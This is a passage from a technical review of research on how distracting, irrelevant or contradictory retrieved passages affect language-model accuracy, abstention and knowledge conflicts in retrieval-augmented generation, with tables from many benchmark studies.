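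In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied the position of the passage containing the answer in a list of up to 30 passages. Models were most accurate when it was near the start or end of the list and least accurate when it was in the middle. With the longer lists, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse than it did with no passages.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of distractor passages. Passages related to the question but lacking the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages sometimes raised it. This suggested that designers might improve a RAG system by adding unrelated text to its prompts.

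### Related passages and random ones

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept prompt length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors. They took questions from four public datasets, including Natural Questions and PopQA, and placed each gold passage in a prompt of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 ranked highly but a checking model judged not to contain the answer. The rest of the prompt was either random Wikipedia passages or filler that repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." The researchers shuffled the passages and tested 200 questions in each setting.

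The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with 128,000-token prompts, which were filler except for the gold passage and the hard distractors.

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of the loss in the first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
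| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |

The first tenth of the hard distractors caused half or more of the loss, rather than the tenth expected if every distractor did the same damage. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the large share of the model's attention that a few related passages take from the filler.

A 128,000-token prompt holds about a thousand passages of 100 to 150 tokens each, so a tenth of it is about a hundred passages. That is much more than the trace of related text that the title suggests is enough to spoil a prompt. The 1% column, with about ten hard distractors, is closer to what a RAG system retrieves. At that level, only the smallest model did much worse. The scores of the three larger models changed by 3.5 points or less, which could be chance with 200 questions.

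The 4,000-token prompts, which have room for about 30 passages, are also closer to ordinary retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.5% when all the distractors were hard and 89.0% when they were all filler. Qwen3-Next scored 88.0% and 93.0%. Replacing filler with related passages therefore lowered scores by 5 to 6.5 points at this length, and the much larger losses occurred only with much longer prompts.

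Some models scored lower with random passages than with filler. In the longest prompts with no hard distractors, replacing filler with random Wikipedia text lowered Qwen2.5's score from 68.0% to 44.5% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 87.0% to 82.5%. Qwen3-Next, the newest and largest of the four models, scored 91.5% with either.

Newer models have less trouble, at least with a handful of documents. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 questions that people had written about long PDFs such as reports and manuals. The researchers added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages to each source document, and these were either related or random. They found the related documents by searching for the same topic, and checked that they didn't contain the answer. The random documents were the related documents from other questions, so the two groups were similar in length and type. These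 are the percentages of correct answers.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 2 related | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and 4 related | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

GPT-5 mini scored 3.0 points lower with two related documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four. The difference is statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pool the results for two and four documents. Gemini hardly changed, and Grok lost several points with four documents of either kind. The researchers ran each condition only once, and the related documents were slightly longer than the random ones, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance or the difference in length.

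These experiments support the 2024 finding that related passages generally do more harm than random ones, though the difference is small for recent models. They offer little evidence for the other half of that finding, that random passages help. In *MUDDLE*, random passages raised the score in one of six comparisons, by one question. The earlier benefit was probably specific to the models and prompts of the time, and it would be a poor reason to add unrelated text to a prompt.

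### Position and length

Gao and colleagues shuffled their passages, and Luo and colleagues kept the source document in the same place for every model. Both methods stop position from distorting the comparison, but neither shows whether position still matters.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured the effect of adding irrelevant passages, using the design from *The Power of Noise*. They tested a version of nanochat, a small language model whose training text is public, so they could choose questions whose answers the model had seen in training. With only the gold passage, the model answered 49.2% of the Natural Questions correctly. When one hard distractor came between the gold passage and the question, the score fell to 44.7%, and with four it fell to 37.8%. The model did best when the gold passage was right next to the question and worst when it was between distractors.

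The weakness reported in 2023 therefore still exists in a recent model, but that model has only 1.9 billion parameters and missed half of the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The effect may be much smaller in large models. Designers can easily guard against it by putting the best passage last, just before the question.

Irrelevant text may do more harm when a model has to weigh a fact than when it only has to look one up. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, gave models information about a company, including a risk disclosure, and asked for an investment judgment. The company information stayed the same while unrelated text grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still find the disclosure when asked about it directly, but its influence on their judgments shrank until it was no larger than the experimental noise. More capable models also lost this influence,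 but at greater lengths.

Similarly, a model planning a birthday menu could include prawns because nothing in the request referred to the user's allergy, even if it correctly answers "prawns" when the user asks what they are allergic to. Tests like *MUDDLE*, in which the model is asked directly for a fact in a document, would miss this failure. In Liu's experiments, restating the disclosure in a structured form next to the decision restored its influence. Splitting the documents into chunks and summarising them did not, because the summaries left out the relevant information.

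### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them notice and ignore useless text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on 11 sets of tasks covering retrieval, reasoning, safety and tool use. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a hard distractor that a language model had written for that question. The table shows some scores for two models. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining several documents, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

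| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

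The mathematics scores are the closest comparison to the 2023 arithmetic experiment. Adding a random document lowered each model's score by about 6 points, or roughly two of the competition's 30 problems. These problems are far harder than the ones from 2023, so models have become less distractible in mathematics, though irrelevant text may still distract them.

Lee and colleagues report that distractors lowered performance by up to 80%. The 80% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, and it is so large partly because they averaged its 11 scores with the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. With hard distractors, this model's harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, mostly because its success rate on retail customer service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.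 For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary average.

A loss of 29% is still large, and it is hard to reconcile with *MUDDLE*, where Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about two points at most. Gemini 3.5 Flash is newer, but the distractors also differed. In *MUDDLE*, Luo and colleagues used real documents returned by a search. Lee and colleagues had a model write the distractors, then removed any that helped to solve the problem. Text written this way may contain false statements, so misinformation may have caused part of the loss. The *MUDDLE* results are probably a better guide to how irrelevant search results affect a current model.

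Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can undermine a model's safety training. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, the test of social bias. But in their table, that fall occurred with hard distractors, while a random document lowered the score only to 90.0%.

When prompts contained distractors, accuracy was lower when models reasoned for longer. This may be partly because models reason for longer about questions that already confuse them. Tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents trusting whatever text a tool returns, so that an early mistake affects later steps.

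### Wrong answers, lost answers and needless abstentions

When distractors lower accuracy, they may have led the model to take an answer from the wrong passage, give up an answer it knew from training, or decline to answer. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. The *MUDDLE* grader, for example, marks a refusal as incorrect, so its scores don't separate refusals from wrong figures.

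Models are most likely to take an answer from the wrong passage when documents are nearly identical. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test in which the AI company Seekr asked models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. When the models received only the right statement, Llama 3.3 70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5 72B answered 92.5% correctly. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, the scores fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. Seekr tracked which document each answer came from and found that models sometimes relied on a similar statement even though the right one was in the prompt.

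These drops were eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so Qwen's could easily be chance. Finding the right year was a much bigger problem. When the system had to search all the statements, Llama was right on 37.1% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 30.4%, and most of the loss in accuracy came from retrieving the wrong record. Restricting the search to the right year would probably prevent many errors of both kinds, much as account labels helped Wang and colleagues find the right person's memories.

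To test whether a distractor can make a model lose an answer it knows, researchers leave out the gold passage and use questions the model can answer closed-book. In *NanoKnow*, where every answer was in the training text, the model scored 22.6% closed-book and 19.4% with one hard distractor. On a second set of questions, its score fell from 16.9% to 15.4%. These are net changes, so the number of lost answers may be higher.

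The Russian search company Yandex found a larger effect while training its own model. As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports, Yandex asked factual questions with and without related documents that didn't contain the answer. Adding the documents lowered scores by a relative 30–40%. The test was harsh because the prompt began with four worked examples whose documents did contain the answer, which would have taught the model to look for answers in the documents.

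The third error is needless abstention, which can occur in every run. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages supplied and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Each row of the table covers 147 runs.

| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
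|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages from an ordinary search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model abstained every time, although it could answer most of the questions without them. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages and "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer.

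The first row, with no passages, differs from the other two in both the text supplied and the permission to answer from memory. Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge in that condition, because an instruction to answer only from the passages makes no sense when there are none. The irrelevant passages may have done no harm by themselves, since a model told to answer only from them has to abstain when they do not contain the answer. An experimenter could separate the two effects by supplying the irrelevant passages and allowing the model to use its own knowledge.

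The experiment is also small, with 37 different questions and one model. But it shows how much the model's behavior depends on the instruction. Abstaining here is right for a legal assistant that answers only from the firm's documents, but annoying in a general chatbot. In the formula, the strict instruction sets a₀ to zero, so when a search fails, the system gives up the answers it could have given from its weights.

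### Partial evidence and the decision to answer

Fasolino's irrelevant passages were clearly off topic, which makes abstaining easy. Retrieved text is often related to the question but incomplete. If a model is asked about the paella and receives only the second half of the March message, "The doctor says never again", it might guess that the doctor ruled out seafood, rice or restaurants.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite answer to the question. This is stricter than relevance, because a passage can be on the right subject without answering the question. Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can do it while a system is running.

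The researchers used this definition to divide questions into those with sufficient context and those without. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often gave wrong answers or abstained even with sufficient context.

One reason to guess is that partial evidence is often useful. It can narrow the possibilities or help the model recall something it learned in training, and Joren and colleagues found cases where insufficient context turned a wrong answer into a right one. A model that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose those right answers.

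Another likely reason is how people score models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Ordinary accuracy tests set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so the model should guess even when it is very unlikely to be right. If the penalty is four times the reward for a right answer, as it might be in medicine, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. A related passage may also raise the model's confidence more than its chance of being right, and then the model will guess too often whatever the penalty.

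Training may add to the problem. Yandex found that when its training data paired synthetic long documents only with questions they answered, the model relied too heavily on whatever text it received. Such pairs do little to teach a model that some documents don't help answer the question.

Joren and colleagues decided when a model should abstain by combining its confidence in its answer with a judgment of whether the context was sufficient. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

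### Shorter lists, filters and training

The simplest remedy is to rerank the candidates and give the model fewer of them. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest how much this could help. On Natural Questions with only hard distractors, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 62.0% with about a thousand passages to 82.5% with about thirty, and Qwen3-Next's rose from 77.5% to 88.0%.

These gains assume that the gold passage stays in the prompt, but rerankers sometimes remove it, as Deng and colleagues saw in EverMemOS. If the models can't answer without the gold passage, the shorter list helps Llama when the reranker keeps that passage more than 75% of the time (62.0 divided by 82.5), and Qwen3-Next when it does so more than 88% of the time. A model that is less affected by distractors gains less from a short list, so it needs a more reliable reranker to benefit.

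A filter tries to remove distractors. Gao and colleagues tested whether the choice of passages to remove affects accuracy. They started with two prompts of 131,000 tokens, one with 80% hard distractors and one with 20%. They removed only hard distractors from the first and only random passages from the second. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both, so the gain came from the shorter prompt. At 27,000 tokens, accuracy was higher with the first prompt, which had almost no hard distractors left, than with the second, which contained almost only hard distractors.

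They conclude that filtering hard distractors helps only when it removes nearly all of them. The experiment doesn't show where the benefit begins, because filtering cut hard distractors from 44% of the prompt to 3% in one step, and their results show that most of the damage occurs below 10%. A filter that shortens the prompt is still useful, whatever explains the gain.

Some filters reject the whole set of passages instead. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) use a small classifier, the Sieve, to check the retrieved passages for misleading ones. If it finds any, the system abstains without running the language model. Otherwise the language model, the Sage, either answers or abstains for lack of evidence. On medical questions, this system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for DTA-chatQA, an earlier system in which a single model learns when to abstain.

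Of the 491 test questions, only 116 came with good evidence and no misleading passages. The benchmark counts abstention as the correct response to the other 375. The published rates imply the following breakdown.

| Outcome | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence: right answer | 54 | 46 |
| Good evidence: wrong answer | 52 | 54 |
| Good evidence: abstained | 10 | 16 |
| Bad evidence: answered | 267 | 86 |
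| Bad evidence: abstained | 108 | 289 |

The new system did slightly worse on the questions with good evidence, and the whole improvement came from abstaining more often on the rest. Some of those abstentions may not have been desirable. In 216 of the 375 cases, the evidence included both a good passage and a misleading one, and a model that used the good passage to answer correctly would still count as wrong. Most of the misleading passages were false statements that the researchers had planted, which may be easier for a classifier to detect than ordinary irrelevant passages.

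After abstaining, a system can still try to remove the passage that caused the problem. On questions where the Sieve had detected a problem, Won and colleagues removed each of the five passages in turn, checked the remaining four again, and passed the cleaned set to the language model. On 113 such questions from one test, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 24.7% when the system kept its original abstention and 71.6% when the questions were sent to an expert or a stronger model. Removing one passage at a time works well when only one of the five was planted, but an ordinary search may return four useless passages and one good one.

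Training can also make a model less distractible. Yandex added training examples that paired questions with irrelevant documents, and the drop in scores that such documents caused in its tests shrank from 30–40% to 10%. A model that scores 70% without documents would then score 63% with irrelevant ones, instead of 42–49%. Yandex does not give the underlying scores, and it measured the improvement on its own diagnostic test, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other kinds of distractor.

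Training seems to affect how well a model handles distractors. Lee and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen3-4B, which had an average score of 24.6 with hard distractors. Changing the prompt raised the score only to 25.0. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered it to 16.7, apparently because the model forgot other skills. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for reasoning that identified the useful information raised it to 33.4. Yandex may have avoided the forgetting because it mixed its examples with a lot of other text during the model's original training.

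## Experiments in which retrieved text contradicts the model

Retrieved passages sometimes contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a search may return an article that names a different chief executive of a company from the one the model learned. The model should follow the article if the company has changed its chief executive, but keep its own answer if the article is wrong. A model that always follows retrieved text will replace its outdated answers but also repeat mistakes in the text. Ignoring retrieved text would avoid those mistakes but leave the model out of date.

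When retrieved text contradicts the model, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. They know the right answers in their experiments, so they can count how often a model makes each kind of error.

### Keeping a wrong answer and giving up a right one

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web pages that disagree about the answers. Scientific evidence supports one page in each pair and contradicts the other. The researchers asked each question with no page, with the correct page, with the incorrect page, and with both. They then defined two error rates:

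$$P_{\text{OR}}=\frac{N(I_{\text{NC}}\cap I_{\text{CC}})}{N(I_{\text{NC}})},\qquad P_{\text{VM}}=\frac{N(C_{\text{NC}}\cap I_{\text{IC}})}{N(C_{\text{NC}})}$$

N is the number of cases, and C and I stand for correct and incorrect answers. The subscripts show what the model received: no page (NC), the correct page (CC) or the incorrect page (IC). P_OR, for over-reliance on parametric knowledge, is the share of incorrect closed-book answers that stay incorrect when the model receives the correct page. P_VM, for vulnerability to misleading context, is the share of correct closed-book answers that the model no longer gives when it receives the incorrect page.

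When retrieved text contradicted its answers, Llama 3.1 8B kept 66.5% of its wrong answers and gave up 58.7% of its right ones. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training, kept 38.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 31.9% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying too much on their own knowledge than by following misleading text.

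That is true of the rates, but the number of errors also depends on how often the model was right without a page. Meditron3-8B answered 82.4% correctly without one, so in 1,000 cases it would have 824 right answers and 176 wrong ones. It would keep 67 of the wrong answers if every page were correct, but lose 263 of the right ones if every page were incorrect, which is about four times as many errors.

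Meditron3-8B scored 91.1% with correct pages and 60.8% with incorrect ones. By the break-even formula, retrieving a single page raises its accuracy only if more than 71% of the retrieved pages are correct. For GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, the threshold is 39%, because it gained more from correct pages and lost less from incorrect ones.

"Over-reliance" may also be the wrong name for some of Llama's errors. Its accuracy fell from 77.9% with no page to 70.0% with the correct page. Per 1,000 cases, it kept 147 wrong answers and changed 153 right answers to wrong ones, even though the page supported the right answer. A tendency to keep its original answers wouldn't explain those 153 changes. Llama probably had trouble reading the pages, which averaged more than 2,300 words, since it did best with short ones.

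The prompts also told models to answer from the page whenever they received one, and from their own knowledge otherwise. A model that repeated a false page was therefore partly following instructions. An early version of the experiment in Canedo (2026), *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, had a similar problem because it told models to use only the supplied facts in one condition but not in the other. This difference made the facts seem harmful on questions that took several steps, and Canedo retracted the finding.

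Giving the passage a fixed weight doesn't solve the dilemma. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) tested this by blending the predictions that Qwen2.5 7B made with and without a passage.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected by a true passage | Right answers kept despite a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| Blend, mostly with the passage | 73.0% | 3.5% |
| Even blend | 31.3% | 12.5% |
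| Blend, mostly without the passage | 6.0% | 36.5% |
| No passage | 0% | 74.3% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the answers with and without the passage would correct about 45% and keep about 38%, and the even blend did worse on both measures. A fixed weight treats true and false passages the same, but a good method has to distinguish them.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two well-known studies seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one and found that models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

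*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to coherence. An article about *The Dark Knight* in which Christopher Nolan's name has been replaced may still mention his other films, a sign that something is wrong. A passage written from scratch around the false name has no such clues. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also tested different models three years apart, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence in a new experiment.

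The size of an error also affects whether a model accepts it. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, used altered facts that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. According to Canedo, models replaced their own knowledge with the retrieved text roughly 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered fact was further from the truth, and more often when they were less confident in their own answer. If the correct drug dose is 20 mg, a model is therefore more likely to accept a false dose of 25 mg than one of 2,000 mg. This offers some protection against typing errors, but small errors in a dose can still be dangerous.

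False reasons make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model had an error rate of 0.9% on a set of questions when it received no advice. A confident note naming a wrong answer, placed before the question, raised the error rate to 29.3%, and adding a false rationale raised it to 90.0%. When the note was tentative, the error rate was 9.3% without the rationale and 64.5% with it. These notes were advice from a person in the scenario, but retrieved articles also tend to give reasons for their claims.

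Retrieved text can mislead a model even when it is true. For example, a true statement about an adult dose could lead a model to give the wrong dose for a child. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models passages with questions they had answered correctly without context. A false passage about the right case led them to the planted wrong answer 75.4% of the time, and a true passage about a different case did so 29.3% of the time. Much of the second figure is due to one older model, OLMo-2-13B; the other five averaged 20.6%.

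### The three-regimes experiment

Jeripity Venkata tested how much the setting of a conflict matters, using 450 PopQA questions split equally among subjects of low, medium and high popularity. Each false sentence used a randomly chosen name of the right type, as in "The director of Breaking Bad is John Farrow." Five models answered the questions under several conditions, for a total of 9,970 calls.

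In the simplest condition, the model received the false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered without context, then received a message that said a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a smaller test with 100 questions, prompts instructed the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The last three columns show how often each model gave the false answer.

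| Model | Closed-book accuracy | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. All five models answered from the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. The three commercial models rarely did so when told to use their own knowledge, so they still had access to what they had learned. Llama and DeepSeek followed that instruction much less reliably.

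Having the model answer first also helped, although not for Gemini. DeepSeek's large drop is partly due to hedging, since it gave neither the true nor the false answer about a quarter of the time. Only telling GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier helped much less, and it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. *Position Matters More Than Channel* reports a similar pattern, in which repeating the model's full earlier answer nearly removed the effect of a wrong note that gave no reasons, while repeating only its conclusion did less.

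Once models had given their own answer, they defended well-known facts more than obscure ones. Claude followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time for the least popular subjects and 71.7% for the most popular. GPT-5.5 went from 94.6% to 71.0%. Jeripity Venkata fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+\beta\,\ln(v+1)$$

Here p is the chance that the model follows the false sentence, v is the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, and a is a constant. The slope β was between −0.38 and −0.50 for all five models. With Claude's slope of −0.39, ten times as many page views would lower a 90% chance of following the sentence to about 79%, a modest effect. The estimate for Gemini is uncertain because its rate barely differed between the groups.

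### What the high rates mean

The 99% rate is probably due in part to the wording of the prompt. "The director of Breaking Bad is John Farrow. Who directed Breaking Bad?" may look like a reading comprehension exercise. The follow-up message, which says that a new source disagrees and repeats the question, may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

Because the scoring looked for names in the answer, a reply such as "The text says John Farrow, but that is incorrect" might count as following the text. Some of the random names were also absurd. John Farrow died decades before *Breaking Bad* was made, and another false sentence named an Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Llama did not follow some of these sentences, so its results partly reflect how implausible the sentences were.

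The models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, and following a false sentence about an unfamiliar film does not mean giving up any knowledge. But these gaps in knowledge explain less of the result than one might expect. When the prompt included GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time if that answer was right and 98.3% of the time if it was wrong.

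Models give the false answer much less often when passages are longer and instructions are clearer. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 gave the false answer about 8% of the time when the prompt allowed it to trust its own knowledge over the documents, and about 20% of the time when the prompt told it to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 6% and 16%.

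These passages were like the ones Longpre and colleagues used, with one changed statement in otherwise accurate text, so the low rates fit the explanation based on coherence. Fluent false passages did more harm in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a test with questions about dated news events. On events from before its training ended, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time, even when the prompt told it to settle conflicts by giving the answer it believed correct. The models and questions differ, so coherence may not account for the whole gap. Still, the rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 are probably better estimates for a RAG system with a sensible prompt than the 98% for GPT-5.5.

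Models also ignore good evidence. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) divided medical questions into separate points and found that, on 28.4% of those points, models relied on what they had learned in training instead of the retrieved evidence. Making a model more likely to reject false passages could raise that figure.

### Errors that the model already finds plausible

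A false passage may be hardest to reject when it repeats a mistake the model tends to make, because the model's own knowledge would then seem to confirm it. The best evidence on this comes from conversations. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes tests in which a user argued for a wrong answer before the model was asked the question again. The researchers grouped the wrong answers by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand.

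| Plausibility to the model | Probability before | Probability after | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| Middle | 0.35% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| High | 29.8% | 59.5% | 60.5% |

Models gave the most plausible wrong answers most often, but they would have given many of them without persuasion. Persuasion caused the largest increase in the middle plausibility group, 38 points compared with 30 in the high group. Retrieved text probably has a weaker effect than pressure from a user, because models gave the wrong answer only 15.1% of the time when the conversation just quoted the false claim, compared with 41.2% under direct pressure.

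*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. If the errors in a retrieved text resemble the model's own, asking the model to check that text may not help much. A second model with different weaknesses would probably be a better checker.

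### Passages that contradict one another

A search often returns several passages that disagree. Including a true passage makes a model much less likely to repeat a false one, but doesn't always prevent this. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that could answer only from a shared store of memories. When the store held one false memory and nothing to contradict it, the models repeated it as fact 97% to 99% of the time. When it also held a true memory, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and named both answers in another 29%. With three or more false memories against one true one, they gave only the false answer 42% of the time.

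The number of passages on each side may therefore sway a model's answer. That number is a weak guide to the truth when several web pages copy the same mistake. Removing near-duplicates before building the prompt would avoid some of these errors.

The order of passages can also affect accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o both health pages, it scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second. Their prompt put the question before the pages, so the first page was next to the question. This agrees with the finding in *NanoKnow* that a small model did best when the right passage was beside the question. But Meditron3-8B scored about the same in either order, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with the correct page second.

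Telling a model that its sources disagree can help. In *Who's Who* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97.9% with a single passage and 36.0% with conflicting passages. Adding a note that the passages conflicted raised the latter score to 58.9%. Llama 3 70B already handled conflicts well, and the note raised its score only from 83.8% to 86.1%.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, report that models readily acknowledge contradictory evidence but often fail to act on it as evidence builds up over several turns. For some questions, the best answer is to describe the disagreement, because a single confident answer could be misleading whichever side the model took. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial questions of this kind with 15,058 documents, or about nine per question.

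### Instructions, source labels and training

Lai and Huang found that asking a model to verify a passage can backfire. Their "verify" prompt told models to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. These are the results for events that happened before the models' training ended.

| Model and prompt | False answer adopted from a false passage | Accuracy with a true passage |
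|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, own judgment | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1, verify | 74.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini, own judgment | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| o4-mini, verify | 87.0% | 64.2% |

Both models did worse with the verify prompt, whether the passage was true or false. For example, o4-mini was asked which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in 2021. With the ordinary prompt, it answered correctly with either passage. With the verify prompt, it gave the false name when the passage was false and abstained when the passage was true.

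The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority. On 902 questions about events after their training, models adopted false answers more often when told to give the passage priority without checking it, and adding the check brought the rate back down. A different prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that models had lost under the verify prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

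When asked about events after its training, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer from the retrieved text about 92% of the time under the ordinary prompt. Retrieval is most useful for such questions, and changing the instructions in the prompt can't give the model knowledge it never had, so protection against false text has to come mainly from the choice of sources.

The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that giving a model permission to use its own knowledge does little harm on questions it can answer. Averaged over seven commercial models, this permission cut the rate of misled answers on TriviaQA from about 22% to 10%, while accuracy with true passages stayed about the same. In a separate check on two small models, telling them to trust documents clearly increased the number of right answers lost to false text, but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that true text corrected.

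The right instruction still depends on the task. Someone who asks what a contract requires wants to know what the document says, even if it contains a factual error, while someone who asks a medical question wants the truth. *Task Matters* (2025) found that plausible conflicting text could greatly reduce a model's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7%.

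Another option is to have the model give two answers, one from the passage and one from its training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested this on questions with misleading passages. With an ordinary short answer, a Qwen model was wrong and gave no warning 69.2% of the time. When it gave both answers, about half of its remaining wrong responses came with a warning that the sources conflicted. After such a warning, the answer from its training contained the right answer 63.6% of the time. Users can check the responses that carry warnings, though some warnings are false alarms.

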